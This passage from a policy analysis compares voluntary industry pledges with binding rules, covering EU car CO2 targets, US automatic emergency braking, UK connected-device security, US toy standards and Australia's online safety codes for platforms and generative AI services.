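The agreement's only numerical checkpoint was in 2003, when ACEA expected its cars to average between 165 and 170 g, though it specified that this was not "a commitment of any sort". The figure was also easy to reach, since a steady decline from 185 g in 1995 to the 140 g target in 2008 would have brought the average to 157 g by 2003. ACEA said progress would be slow until better fuels and new models arrived, but an average of 170 g in 2003 would have left 30 g to cut in five years, after a cut of 15 g in the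 previous eight.

The averages below come from the European Commission's *Monitoring the CO2 emissions from new passenger cars in the EU* (2010). The steady path is a straight line from 185 g in 1995 to 140 g in 2008.

| Year | ACEA average (g/km) | Steady path (g/km) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 170.4 | 167.7 | 2.7 |
| 2001 | 168.2 | 164.2 | 4.0 |
| 2002 | 165.6 | 160.8 | 4.8 |
| 2003 | 163.7 | 157.3 | 6.4 |
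| 2004 | 161.8 | 153.8 | 8.0 |
| 2005 | 161.1 | 150.4 | 10.7 |
| 2006 | 160.8 | 146.9 | 13.9 |
| 2007 | 158.1 | 143.5 | 14.6 |
| 2008 | 153.3 | 140.0 | 13.3 |

When the Commission assessed ACEA's promise, it reduced emissions figures by 0.7% to allow for a change in the test. This adjustment is about 1 g, so ACEA missed its target by at least 12 g.

ACEA reached its 2003 target range in 2000 and so looked successful for years. The European Commission's *Implementing the Community Strategy to Reduce CO2 Emissions from Cars* (2006) found that the carmakers had met all their obligations up to 2004. It also calculated that ACEA would now have to cut emissions by 3.3% a year, compared with about 2% at a steady pace since 1995. ACEA could give no firmer assurance than before that it would succeed. In Just Auto's *Cars won't make '08 CO2 goal*, an unnamed EU official expected a result between 145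 and 148 g and said the coming miss was common knowledge but "politically incorrect" to mention.

In February 2007 the European Commission announced that it would propose a law because the voluntary agreement "did not succeed" (*Results of the review of the Community Strategy to reduce CO2 emissions*, 2007). The announcement was late because the environment commissioner wanted binding limits and the industry commissioner opposed them, according to Agence Europe's *Commission to present revised CO2 emission reduction strategy for cars on Wednesday* (2007).

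An automatic trigger would not necessarily have been faster. If it had depended on missing the 2008 target, it could not have taken effect until the Commission published the 2008 average in January 2010, after the EU had already passed a law. A trigger based on the 2003 range would never have taken effect, because ACEA met it. A trigger based on the steady path would have taken effect much earlier, but ACEA had refused to commit to any intermediate figure.

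### The law that followed

The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EC) No 443/2009* (2009) sets an average of 130 g of CO2 per kilometre for new cars. Each manufacturer has its own target, adjusted for the weight of its cars, and the Commission publishes the results every year. Through 2018, a company that exceeded its target paid €5 per car for the first gram over, €15 for the second, €25 for the third and €95 for each gram after that. From 2019, every gram cost €95. A company that sold a million cars and exceeded its target by 5 g would have owed €235 million in 2015 and €475 million in 2019.

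The law also contained concessions. Only 65% of each company's cars counted in 2012, and the share rose to 100% in 2015. Cars that emitted less than 50 g counted as up to 3.5 cars each, which lowered a company's average. Companies could also claim up to 7 g for approved technologies whose savings the standard test did not measure.

Meanwhile the EU had pushed back the deadline for its 120 g aim. In 1996 the deadline was 2005, or 2010 at the latest. The 1998 agreement referred to "moving further towards" 120 g by 2012, and in 2006 the EU's heads of government confirmed 2012 as the date. In 2007 the Commission split the aim, so that engine technology would cut emissions to 130 g and other measures, such as better tyres and biofuels, would cut the last 10 g. The 2009 law kept this split but did not fully apply the 130 g target until 2015. In 2010 the Commission concluded that even the 2012 aim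 was unlikely to be met, according to a summary by the European Parliament.

The binding target was 10 g stricter than the voluntary one, and meeting it required carmakers to cut emissions faster than before. If ACEA's average had kept falling at its 2000 to 2007 pace of about 1.8 g a year, it would have been about 144 g in 2015. But the carmakers got seven more years and paid nothing for missing the 2008 target. Once the law was in place, the Commission stopped measuring progress towards the old voluntary targets.

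### A head start or a lost decade for Europe

Average CO2 emissions from ACEA members' new cars did fall, by 17% between 1995 and 2008, even though cars became heavier and more powerful. According to the European Commission, the average new car weighed 1,099 kg in 1995 and 1,380 kg in 2007, although the later figure covers more countries. The Commission also found that better technology produced most of the reduction, while the taxes and labels had little effect.

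It's harder to show that the promise caused the fall in emissions. Emissions fell fastest in the late 1990s, but the carmakers only signed in July 1998. Diesel's share of ACEA's sales rose from 24% in 1995 to 52% in 2004, and diesel cars emitted about 14 to 17 g/km less than petrol ones. The switch to diesel could account for 4 or 5 of the 24 g/km that ACEA cut in those years, and buyers may have wanted diesel cars anyway for their lower fuel bills. There is also no comparison group, because Japanese and Korean carmakers made the same promise.

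The largest annual drop came in 2008, after the Commission had announced a law. The average for all new cars fell by 5.2 g that year, compared with 2.6 g in 2007. This suggests that preparing a law had more effect than saying for ten years that one would be considered. But carmakers take years to develop a model, so most of the cars sold in 2008 were probably designed before the announcement. The financial crisis may also have changed what people bought, although the Commission saw no substantial shift to smaller cars.

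On the other hand, a law might have come much sooner. The Commission proposed the 2009 law in December 2007, and the law applied to some cars four years later and to all cars after seven. If the Commission had made a similar proposal in July 1998 instead of accepting the promise, the same timetable would have made a limit fully binding by mid-2005, three years before the voluntary deadline. The 13 g/km shortfall added about 2.3 million tonnes of CO2 a year, assuming people drove each of the 11.5 million cars that ACEA members sold in 2008 for 15,000 km annually.

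Parliament could not pass a law alone, though, and in 1996 ministers had asked for an agreement. The EU also had no independent data on the emissions of new cars. It set up a monitoring system in 2000 to check the promises, and the 2009 law relied on that experience. The argument that the agreement caused delay is therefore more convincing for the years after 2003, when officials could see from the data that the gap was widening, than for 1998.

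### America's automatic brakes

Automatic emergency braking uses cameras, radar or lasers to detect an imminent crash and applies the brakes if the driver doesn't react. In September 2015 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator for car safety, and the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by car insurers, challenged carmakers to make it standard. By March 2016, 20 companies with more than 99% of the American market had promised to do so. The deadlines were 1 September 2022 for nearly all cars and lighter trucks, and 1 September 2025 for trucks between 8,501 and 10,000 pounds (IIHS, 2016).

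The regulator said its regulatory work would continue, but it did not threaten to impose a rule if the companies failed. It estimated that the promise would make the brakes standard three years sooner than a rule could, and it considered 2025 the earliest realistic date for a rule.

The companies agreed to a low performance standard. According to NHTSA (2016), a car had to slow by at least 10 mph in a test at either 12 or 25 mph, or by at least 5 mph in both tests. A car that slowed from 25 to 15 mph before hitting the vehicle in front therefore passed, although it still had 36% of its original kinetic energy. The standard did not require cars to brake for pedestrians.

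Each carmaker's results under the American braking agreement were published every year, unlike results under the European emissions agreement. NHTSA's first update covered vehicles built in the year to August 2017, when Tesla and Mercedes-Benz had almost finished fitting automatic emergency braking and Porsche and Jaguar Land Rover had not started. The later updates were, in order, NHTSA's *10 automakers equipped most of their 2018 vehicles with automatic emergency braking*, another from NHTSA, and IIHS's *10 automakers fulfill automatic emergency braking pledge ahead of schedule* and *Three more automakers fulfill pledge to make autobrake nearly universal*. CollisionWeek's *IIHS Reports Vehicle Manufacturers Fulfilled Autonomous Braking Pledge* (2024) covers the final year.

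| Year to 31 August | Companies that had met the promise, out of 20 | Progress of others |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 2 above 95% | General Motors 20%, Ford 2% |
| 2018 | 3 at 93% or more | Ten companies above 50% |
| 2019 | 4 | |
| 2020 | 10 | |
| 2021 | 12 | Stellantis (formerly Fiat Chrysler) 43% |
| 2022 | 15 | General Motors and four others still short |
| 2023 | 20 | |

All 20 companies met the target for lighter vehicles, but several did so only near the deadline. Stellantis raised the share of its lighter vehicles with automatic brakes from 43% to more than 95% in a single year. Heavier trucks were further behind. In the year to August 2023, two years before the deadline for these trucks, General Motors fitted automatic brakes to 6% of them and Stellantis to 47%, according to IIHS's *Automakers fulfill autobrake pledge for light-duty vehicles*.

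### A stricter rule with a moving deadline

In November 2021 Congress ordered the Department of Transportation to write minimum standards for crash-avoidance technology. In May 2023 NHTSA, the department's road safety agency, proposed that cars be able to avoid hitting another vehicle at up to 50 mph, according to the Adirondack Daily Enterprise's *Automatic emergency braking reaches benchmark* (2024). The final rule, issued in May 2024, raised this to 62 mph.

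*The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* (Harris, Cheatum and Brown, 2026) describes the other requirements. The brakes must engage at up to 90 mph when a collision with a vehicle is imminent and at up to 45 mph for a pedestrian, and the system must detect pedestrians in darkness. The rule covers cars and trucks up to 10,000 pounds. Most manufacturers had until September 2029 to comply, and small ones until September 2030. NHTSA expected the rule to prevent at least 360 deaths and over 24,000 injuries a year.

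The carmakers' trade association, the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, and several manufacturers asked NHTSA to reconsider the braking rule. In November 2024 the agency made minor corrections and kept the 2029 date. John Bozzella, the association's president, called this "a disastrous decision" that would frustrate drivers and raise prices without really improving safety. The association challenged the rule in a federal appeals court on 17 January 2025, three days before President Trump took office. In February the government asked the court to pause the case while it reviewed the rule. The association did not object, and the case was still on hold in April 2026.

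On 24 November 2026 NHTSA proposed giving carmakers two more years to meet its automatic emergency braking standard. Its press release is titled *Trump's Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*, but the 2029 deadline stands unless NHTSA adopts the proposal after a 60-day comment period. Most manufacturers would then have until September 2031 and small ones until September 2032. The agency said that cars from the 2025 model year still had trouble avoiding collisions at high speed and in low light. It also asked for evidence on whether the standard is practicable and how often the brakes engage when they shouldn't, so it may change the standard itself as well as the deadline.

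The campaign group Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety called the change an "unnecessary delay" (Perez, 2026, *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars*). The group found the decision especially puzzling because the department was speeding up the introduction of driverless cars, which also rely on automatic braking.

### What the American promise delivered

The brakes became standard about six years before the rule's current deadline and eight years before the proposed one. Part of that lead exists only because work on the rule started late. The 2029 deadline falls almost eight years after Congress ordered the rule in 2021. If NHTSA had started in March 2016 and worked at the same pace, cars would have had to comply by early 2024, only a few months after the last companies fulfilled their promise. That rule would probably have been weaker than the 2024 one,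 because the technology was less advanced in 2016.

IIHS research found that cars with both automatic braking and a collision warning have half as many rear-end crashes. In 2016 the institute estimated that the promise would prevent 28,000 crashes and 12,000 injuries by 2025, and it later raised the estimate to 42,000 crashes and 20,000 injuries. Both estimates are forecasts, and they depend on how many cars would have had automatic braking without the promise. Luxury brands were already adding the brakes, and safety ratings and buyers would have put pressure on the rest. The late surge at Stellantis and General Motors is better evidence that the deadline mattered, because demand alone would probably have produced a more gradual rise.

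The forecasts also cover only rear-end crashes. The systems work less well against motorcycles and large trucks than against cars, as IIHS acknowledged in Auto Dealer Today's *AEB Systems More Common But Could Be Better* (2023). The rule's estimate of 24,000 injuries prevented each year is much higher than the promise's estimate of 20,000 over several years. This comparison somewhat overstates the rule's advantage, because the earlier figure covers a period when most cars on the road did not yet have automatic emergency braking.

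There is some evidence that the low standard held back better systems. Consumers Union, the policy arm of the magazine Consumer Reports, was already calling in 2017 for brakes that work on highways and detect pedestrians. Eight years later, automatic braking still struggled at high speed and in the dark, conditions the promise had not covered. NHTSA's administrator, Jonathan Morrison, said the technology "has not progressed as much as expected". He also said that almost all new cars already have automatic braking, so the success of the voluntary promise may have made it easier to postpone the rule.

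However, the companies went beyond the agreed minimum. William Wallace of Consumer Reports said in early 2024 that the brakes on new cars typically detected pedestrians, and that this progress "sets the stage" for strong federal standards. High-speed braking may also be difficult, because a car has to recognise an obstacle from further away without stopping for harmless objects. The claim that the promise caused a delay depends on whether NHTSA would have started a rule sooner without it, and the evidence doesn't establish that.

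NHTSA has also delayed an update to its consumer ratings, another source of pressure on the companies. It had planned to apply tougher braking criteria in its five-star ratings from the 2026 model year, but postponed them by a year after a carmakers' group complained that the agency had not published its pedestrian crash test procedures, according to Claims Journal's *NHTSA Agrees to Industry Request to Delay New Car Rating Updates* (2025).

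A conversion clause would have been hard to write in 2016. Making the companies' own standard binding from 2022 would have forced the slowest companies to finish a year sooner but done nothing for pedestrians or highway driving. To require cars to avoid a collision at 62 mph, the regulator would have had to guess what carmakers could build, and it is still asking them about that ten years later.

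## Industry standards made law: connected devices in Britain and toys in America

A regulator that can't predict what firms will be able to build can copy what they have already agreed to do. It must then decide how much of the voluntary standard to copy and what happens when the standard changes. Britain made three of its 13 guidelines for internet-connected household devices compulsory in 2024 and had added no others by April 2026. The United States made nearly all of the toy industry's safety standard compulsory in 2009, and each later revision also becomes law unless the safety regulator rejects it.

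### Britain's code and its warning

In 2016 attackers used malicious software called Mirai to take over internet-connected cameras and other devices, many of which still had factory-set passwords such as "admin". They flooded other computers with traffic from these devices, temporarily cutting people off from Netflix and Twitter. Most of the harm from such attacks falls on people who never bought the devices, so makers lose little by selling insecure ones. Shoppers also couldn't easily tell which devices were secure.

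The UK government's March 2018 report, *Secure by Design*, proposed a draft code of practice for makers of connected devices. Ministers wanted the market to solve the problem, but warned that if it didn't do so quickly, "then we will look to make these guidelines compulsory through law". They promised to review progress during 2018. The warning was a regulatory threat but not a conversion clause, because it set no date and no test for whether the market had acted quickly enough.

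The final version, the UK government's *Code of Practice for consumer IoT security* (2018), came out that October. IoT, the "Internet of Things", refers to everyday objects that connect to the internet. The code gives priority to the first three of its 13 guidelines, which cover passwords, a public contact point for reporting security flaws, and software updates. The other ten include encrypting sensitive data in transit, checking device software for tampering, and making it easy for owners to delete their personal data.

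On 1 May 2019, six and a half months after publishing its voluntary code, the government opened a consultation on a law, so makers had little time to show that they would follow the code without one.

### Slow adoption

Security researchers who find a flaw in a device need a way to report it to the company. Otherwise they have to keep quiet, go to the authorities or publish the flaw while the devices are still open to attack. Outsiders can check a maker's website for a reporting channel, so compliance with this guideline is easier to measure than compliance with most others.

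The *Government response to the Regulatory proposals for consumer Internet of Things* (2020), from DCMS, then the ministry for digital policy, gives the main evidence against the voluntary approach. Of 331 makers supplying the British market in 2018, over 90% lacked a programme for reporting vulnerabilities that met the standard the government expected. The consultancy Copper Horse has counted makers with any reporting channel every year since then, and *The State of Vulnerability Disclosure Policy Usage in Global Consumer IoT* (Panesar, Neve and colleagues, 2026) gives the results.

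| Year | Makers with a reporting channel | What happened in Britain |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 9.7% | Government publishes the code |
| 2019 | 13.3% | Government consults on a law |
| 2020 | 18.9% | Government names the three requirements |
| 2021 | 21.6% | |
| 2022 | 27.1% | Parliament passes the Act |
| 2023 | 24.0% | Regulations fill in the details |
| 2024 | 35.6% | Law takes effect in April |
| 2025 | 40.5% | |

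The share rose by about four percentage points a year between 2018 and 2022, while the government was threatening, preparing and passing a law. It fell in 2023 because the researchers greatly expanded their list of makers, then rose by nearly 12 points in 2024, when the law took effect. The share of makers that met the Act's full requirements on reporting flaws more than doubled that year.

Makers had known since January 2020 which three requirements were coming, and most waited. Economic models predict this delay when a later law only repeats the voluntary code. However, the evidence is rough. Copper Horse's worldwide list, now 491 makers, includes companies that may not sell in Britain. Other governments were also preparing similar rules, which could explain part of the rise.

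### Three guidelines out of thirteen

The consultation offered a choice between the top three guidelines and all 13. Under the broader option, retailers could have sold only devices with a label showing that the maker followed the whole code. Many respondents accepted the top three as a baseline, and several wanted all 13 or more. One warned of "a race to the bottom" in which makers would follow the three compulsory guidelines and neglect the rest.

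Ministers chose three of the guidelines. They argued that these would protect people against the most basic weaknesses, such as those Mirai exploited, and that introducing requirements in stages would give manufacturers time to adapt. Some of the other guidelines did not suit every device. The choice also made the law easier to enforce, because an inspector can read a support period on a website but may need a laboratory to find out how a doorbell stores its passwords.

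"Three of 13" overstates how much of the code became law, because Parliament and ministers took only parts of two of the three guidelines.

| Guideline | What the code asks for | What the law requires |
|---|---|---|
| Passwords | No universal default passwords | No universal default or easily guessable passwords |
| Reporting flaws | A public contact point, and timely action on reports | Published information on how to report a flaw and when to expect a response |
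| Updates | Secure, timely updates, and a published minimum support period | A published minimum support period |

Only the password rule changes the device itself. A maker has to say how long it will provide security updates, but the law doesn't set a minimum period. BSI, Britain's standards body, matches the law to four provisions of the European standard for connected devices, which grew out of the British code. Makers certify their own compliance in a statement supplied with each product.

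The ten guidelines that ministers left out contain most of the code's engineering measures, including encryption, secure password storage and protection against tampering. One of the ten, on personal data, mostly restates data protection law, which already bound makers. The remaining guidelines had been voluntary since 2018, and DCMS encouraged makers to follow them where appropriate.

### Two years of the British law

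The law took effect on 29 April 2024, six years after the government's first warning. It also requires retailers to check that the products they stock comply. In 2025 Panesar and colleagues looked at the most popular device makers on sale at large retailers. At British retailers, 86% of the makers had a reporting channel, compared with about 77% in continental Europe and 78% in the United States. All the makers sampled at Currys, John Lewis and Argos had one, but only 60% of those on Amazon's British site did.

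These figures suggest that the law has had some effect, but they don't show how much. The American share rose from 45% in 2024, while the British share rose less, from 73%. Some of the American increase came from a change in method. In 2025 the researchers counted at most 15 makers per retailer, while in 2024 they had counted 29 at Walmart, including less popular brands that were less likely to have a channel. Makers also tend to sell the same product in many countries, so the British law may have raised the American figure too.

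The law seems to have had less effect on obscure makers. Of the 68 that Copper Horse added to its list in 2025, only 16 had a way to report flaws. Across all 491 makers, 28% met both parts of the Act's reporting requirement, a policy and a timetable for responding. Tefal's manuals gave a web address for reporting flaws, but by 2025 the page no longer loaded.

Official compliance data are limited. The Office for Product Safety and Standards (OPSS), which enforces the law, assessed over 100 products and checked more than 200 makers' reporting policies in the year to March 2026. It found some breaches and helped companies correct them, but it did not publish the share that complied. Its annual report for that year does give a compliance rate for producers of industrial and car batteries, 87% of whom met their duties.

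OPSS also publishes its formal enforcement actions. Those from October 2025 to March 2026 concern construction products, toys and foaming soap, and none was taken under the connected device law. The agency describes its work so far as building evidence for future enforcement. That is a reasonable way to begin, but a maker that ignored the law for its first two years had little sign that it would face a penalty.

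### A list that stayed at three

In 2020 the British government repeated its intention to mandate more than the three requirements as technology changed. The minister, Matt Warman, wrote that "we will not stop there". The government also promised to review the code every two years.

Adding a requirement doesn't take a new Act, because section 1 of the UK Parliament's *Product Security and Telecommunications Infrastructure Act 2022* lets the Secretary of State specify security requirements by regulation. Yet the UK government's *Government response to the call for views on enterprise connected device security*, updated in April 2026, still describes the law as the same three requirements. Ministers could use this power to make the rest of the code binding, but nothing obliges them to do so or to explain why they haven't.

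European law is going further than Britain's minimum requirements. According to the law firm Mishcon de Reya, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act has required makers to report vulnerabilities and incidents since 11 September 2026, and its full product requirements apply from 11 December 2027. Companies selling the same device in both markets may therefore improve it for British buyers too.

Britain is going through the same stages with devices made for businesses, which the 2022 Act doesn't cover. In 2025 the government proposed a voluntary code for them, with 11 principles and 62 guidelines. Of those who answered the question, 78% wanted a law. The government said it would shorten the code and assess options for regulation, and warned that new primary legislation can take several years.

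Makers of business devices sometimes act without a law. Copper Horse found that 44 of the 48 business suppliers it tracks had a reporting policy, more than twice the rate among consumer brands, probably because business customers ask about security before they buy. But research for the government found that business devices too often lack adequate security features, so a reporting policy is weak evidence that a device is safe.

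### America's self-updating toy standard

ASTM International, a private standards body, publishes a toy safety standard called F963, which was voluntary until Congress passed the Consumer Product Safety Improvement Act of 2008. The 2007 version became compulsory on 10 February 2009, according to the US Consumer Product Safety Commission's rule *Safety Standard Mandating ASTM F963 for Toys* (2017). Congress adopted nearly all of the standard, leaving out mainly the sections that repeated existing federal rules, such as those on flammability.

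The Act also specifies what happens when ASTM revises the standard:

1. ASTM notifies the Commission of the revision.
2. The Commission has 90 days to tell ASTM that it has determined that the revision does not improve the safety of toys.
3. If the Commission doesn't object, the revised standard becomes law 180 days after ASTM's notice.

Under the toy law, a revised standard "shall be considered" a federal safety standard once the 180 days have passed. If the Commission does nothing, the new version replaces the old one. This wording rules out the light bulb makers' argument that a ban needs an official's order.

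The 2017 revision is an example of how the clause works. *CPSC Approves ASTM F963-17 Safety Standard for Toys in Direct Final Rule* (2018), a bulletin from the testing company Intertek, gives the dates of ASTM's notice and the final rule. The two deadlines follow from the Act.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 1 September 2017 | ASTM notifies the Commission |
| 15 November 2017 | Commission staff circulate a draft rule |
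| 30 November 2017 | The 90 days for objecting end |
| 4 December 2017 | The Commission publishes its rule |
| 28 February 2018 | The 180 days end and the revision becomes law |

Most of the changes were editorial, apart from a significant one on toys that fire projectiles. The Commission objected to one change, which would have exempted toys that children push or pull from a limit on how loud a toy may be, because it believed the exemption would make the standard less effective. The rest of the revision became law, so the Commission can reject one part of a revision and accept the others.

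ASTM has revised F963 five times since the 2007 version. According to Intertek's *US ASTM F963 for Toys*, the latest revision became compulsory on 20 April 2024. Britain's first three device requirements took effect nine days later.

The toy case is better evidence about keeping a law up to date than about whether a threatened mandate raises compliance, because Congress hadn't promised years ahead to convert the standard. One revision of the toy standard became law in six months. British ministers have had the power to add to their list of security requirements for connected devices since December 2022, but the list still has only three.

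### Who writes the law?

The main objection to automatic updating is that it hands lawmaking to an industry committee. Toy companies help write ASTM's standards, and a revision binds every company that sells toys in the United States, including competitors that had no say in it, without legislators voting on the text. The same objection applies to the European technical standards for AI, which private standards bodies are writing to spell out EU law.

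The Commission can refuse a revision, as it did with the push-toy exemption. Congress also made the standard easier to raise than to lower, since the Commission can block a revision that does not improve safety. But it has only 90 days to examine each revision. If the Commission is short of staff or unsympathetic to regulation, it may not object in time, and a weaker rule can become law.

Refusing a new version also doesn't help when the committee leaves something out. The 2023 version has no performance requirements for aquatic toys such as neck floats, the inflatable rings that hold a baby's head above water, so the Commission wrote its own rule for them, according to CPSC's *Mandatory Toy Safety Standards*. The committee also sets the pace. It issued no new version between 2017 and 2023, so the law may not have kept up with the dangers in those years, even though it matched the industry's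 standard.

Britain leaves the decision to a minister who answers to Parliament. This is an advantage, but industry helped write the British code too, and a minister can leave the list unchanged without ever having to defend that choice. Britain's frozen list is also likely to do more harm than a frozen list of toy rules would, because device security changes much faster than most toy hazards.

Britain could have combined the two approaches. The code already provided for a review at least every two years. The Act could have made any guideline recommended by a review binding after 180 days unless the minister refused it and gave reasons. Ministers would then have had to act to keep the law at three requirements. They would first have needed to rewrite many of the guidelines, because a court can't easily enforce instructions such as keeping software updates "timely".

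## Australia's online safety codes and the regulator's power to replace them

Australia's online safety regulator has used her power over industry codes, which is similar to a power that British ministers hold over connected devices but have not used.

Under the Online Safety Act 2021, industry associations draft codes on illegal and age-restricted material for eight parts of the internet industry, from social media to device makers. The eSafety Commissioner, Julie Inman Grant, registers or refuses each code. A registered code binds every company in that part of the industry, including those that belong to no association. Companies can therefore influence the content of the binding rules but are unlikely to avoid them.

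### How a draft becomes binding

The Commissioner's office, also called eSafety, explains the process in eSafety's *Online Safety Codes and Standards Regulatory Guidance* (2025):

1. The Commissioner asks industry associations for a code that deals with a list of matters.
2. The associations draft the code, consult the public and submit it.
3. If she is satisfied that the code provides "appropriate community safeguards", she can register it, which makes it enforceable.
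4. If she refuses it, she can write an industry standard instead. She must consult the public, and Parliament has a set period in which to reject the standard.

The eSafety Commissioner can write a standard if she judges a draft code inadequate, and the Act sets no date or numerical threshold for that decision. She can also write one if a code she has already registered proves deficient.

Companies have a reason to prefer a code to a standard. If a company breaches a code, the Commissioner can direct it to comply, and the company risks a fine only if it disobeys. The company can also ask a tribunal to review the direction. If a company breaches a standard, the Commissioner can go straight to court. By December 2025, the maximum penalty for each breach was A$9.9 million for an individual and A$49.5 million for a company.

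### The first round

The first codes covered the most serious material, such as child sexual exploitation, terrorist propaganda, and instructions for crime or drug use. The dates come from eSafety's *Background to the Phase 1 industry codes* and *Register of industry codes and industry standards for online safety*.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 11 April 2022 | Commissioner asks six associations for eight codes by 9 September |
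| June 2022 | She extends the deadline to 18 November |
| 18 November 2022 | Associations submit their drafts |
| 9 February 2023 | She finds the drafts inadequate and asks for new ones by 9 March, later 31 March |
| 31 May to 1 June 2023 | She accepts five codes, refuses two and postpones a decision on search engines |
| 12 September 2023 | She registers a redrafted search engine code |
| 16 December 2023 | The first five codes take effect |
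| 12 March 2024 | The search engine code takes effect |
| 21 June 2024 | She registers two standards in place of the refused codes |
| 22 December 2024 | The standards take effect |

The extensions added about three months. The refusals added more, because companies under the two standards came under binding duties a year later than those under the first five codes. Consultation took up part of that year, as did the period when Parliament could reject the standards, which ended on 18 November 2024, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Adopted Online Safety Industry Standard 2024*.

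One refused code, which covered messaging, email, dating and online games, did not require email services and some partly encrypted messaging services to detect known child sexual abuse material. The other covered "designated internet services", a category that includes most websites and apps as well as file storage such as iCloud and Google Drive. eSafety's *Summary of Reasons* (2023) gives two main objections to this second code. Storage services did not have to look for known abuse or terrorist material or invest in ways to disrupt it, and they did not have to enforce their own rules if they believed they could not review what users stored.

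The associations said they could not agree to scanning "due to privacy concerns and key differences in service offerings". The Commissioner answered that services could use hash matching, which compares a file's digital fingerprint with those of images experts have already verified, without anyone looking at the file. Some large storage companies already did this.

In her letter about the first draft, *Invitation to respond and/or submit amended draft code* (2023), the eSafety Commissioner pointed out that the draft fell short of voluntary principles on child abuse material that companies including Apple, Google, Microsoft and Dropbox had endorsed since 2020. The associations were therefore offering less in a binding code than some of the biggest companies had already promised voluntarily.

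### What the standard changed

eSafety's *Online Safety (Designated Internet Services—Class 1A and Class 1B Material) Industry Standard* (2024) replaced the refused code for websites, apps and storage. The main differences are these:

| Subject | Refused code, March 2023 | Standard, in force December 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Known child sexual abuse images | Only the highest-risk sites have to look for them | Storage services and high-risk AI generators must also detect and remove them |
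| Known terrorist material | Storage services have no duty to look for it | Storage services must detect it when users distribute it, and look in stored files if they suspect it is there |
| New abuse material | Only the highest-risk sites have to invest in disrupting it | Storage services must also disrupt it, and those with 500,000 or more monthly Australian users must fund better tools |
| A service's own rules | A storage service can leave them unenforced if it considers itself unable to review files | It must enforce them appropriately, and in court must produce evidence that it did |
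| Generative AI | No separate category | Specific duties for high-risk AI generators and for sites that distribute models |

The standard also excuses a company from using a detection technology if doing so is not technically feasible or reasonably practicable, would build a systemic weakness into its service, or would weaken end-to-end encryption. The company must then take "appropriate alternative action". The associations' first draft had excused companies from anything that would make encryption "or other information security measures less effective", which the Commissioner called a very low bar. She kept the protection for encryption and narrowed the rest of that exception.

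In some places the standard is milder than the code she had asked for. In her February letter she asked for storage services to look for known terrorist material proactively, but the standard requires them to search stored files only when they have reason to suspect such material is there and more than one person has opened it. She had also wanted storage services in general to invest in new technology, but the standard requires a formal investment programme only from large ones.

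### Search engines and generative AI

The associations submitted their first search engine draft on 18 November 2022, twelve days before OpenAI released ChatGPT. By the following June, search companies had announced AI features that could write answers and make images. The Commissioner said the draft was "not fit for purpose" because these features could produce fake child abuse images and extremist propaganda. eSafety asked for a new draft within four weeks. About ten weeks later, the associations submitted one that covered the AI features.

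Waiting for a revised draft delayed the search engine code by three months compared with the first five codes. If the eSafety Commissioner had registered the earlier draft, search engines would have had a binding code that was out of date on its first day, and changing it would have required a new code or a finding that the old one was deficient. A later code on age-restricted material goes further by requiring search engines to protect Australian children from pornography and high-impact violence in AI-written answers.

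### What AI companies have to do

The standard for websites and apps defines a "high impact" generative AI service as one that people can use to make material that Australia's classification system would ban or restrict as explicit pornography. eSafety (2024) gives some apps that "nudify" photographs as an example. These services must:

- prevent outputs that contain child sexual exploitation or terrorist material;
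- regularly test their models for this risk, and adjust them afterwards;
- make AI outputs distinguishable, for example by embedding a marker of where they came from;
- automatically detect child abuse material in training data, prompts and outputs.

A service stays out of this category if its controls make the risk "immaterial", which eSafety interprets as a very low likelihood. Companies therefore have a reason to build safeguards early. But they assess their own risk first, so a company with weak controls may wrongly conclude that the duties don't apply. eSafety warns in its guidance that even general-purpose services that ban such material typically carry some risk, because users find ways around the safeguards.

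A company that only supplies a pre-trained model for other businesses to build into their products has much lighter duties. It falls into the lowest tier, so it must give the Commissioner information on request and tell her about certain changes, but it does not have to test the model. Sites where people share models must require uploaders to take steps against misuse, and must act if they learn that someone is using a model to make abuse or terrorist material.

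These duties are legally binding, unlike Australia's separate voluntary AI safety standard. They overlap with AI companies' own safety policies in one area, instructions for carrying out a terrorist act, which count as terrorist material. But the duties depend on what a service can produce for its users, so training a far more capable model creates no new duty until someone offers it to the public.

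### Age checks and companion chatbots

The second round of codes dealt with pornography and other material unsuitable for children. The Commissioner asked for the codes in July 2024 and moved the deadline from December to the end of February 2025. She registered nine codes in 2025 and refused none. The last six, which cover social media, messaging, websites and AI services, took effect on 9 March 2026, according to eSafety's *Online Safety Codes and Standards*.

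Under these codes, high-risk services must check that users are at least 18 and keep children away from the restricted material. Accepted methods include photo identification, facial age estimation and credit card checks, but asking users to state their age is not enough.

The codes for social media and messaging also cover companion chatbots, which simulate personal relationships through human-like conversation. They apply to a chatbot if it can produce restricted material, such as pornography or content about self-harm, and lacks controls that make the risk of producing it immaterial.

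The definition leaves a gap, because a chatbot that never produces such material can still encourage a child to depend on it. In 2026 the lower house amended a bill for a "digital duty of care" to include chatbots that simulate intimacy and encourage dependence, as Telecompaper's *Australia tightens digital safety rules with new AI chatbot restrictions* reports. The amendment does not ban children from using chatbots. Parliament passed the legislation on 25 November 2026, according to Children of the Digital Age's *Australia Makes Technology Companies Responsible for Preventing Online Harm* (2026). The legislation covers harmful design features as well as harmful material.

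### Evidence of compliance

eSafety's guidance describes a gradual approach to enforcement, which starts with informal requests and moves through formal warnings and directions to fines. In extreme cases a court can order a service to stop operating in Australia. The regulator learns about breaches from complaints, its own checks and reports that the companies write.

Recent evidence on compliance is negative but imprecise. In October 2026 eSafety warned that some major technology companies were not doing enough to keep children safe, and threatened further penalties (The Queenslander's *Online gaming giants told to lift safety standards* (2026)). Later that month, seven months after the last age-restriction codes took effect, it called for better protection from harmful AI content (The Queenslander's *Watchdog warns kids at risk from surging AI deepfakes* (2026)). Neither warning includes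 a compliance rate, and a regulator that wants stronger powers has reason to stress failures.

In November, after ten years in the job, Inman Grant argued that company policies and assurances cannot establish whether safeguards work, according to Telecompaper's *eSafety Commissioner calls for greater technical scrutiny of online platforms*. She wants regulators to have stronger powers to examine platforms and AI systems directly. Making a code binding gave her the power to punish breaches, but that power is of limited use if she cannot detect them.

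### Objections from industry, privacy and civil liberties groups

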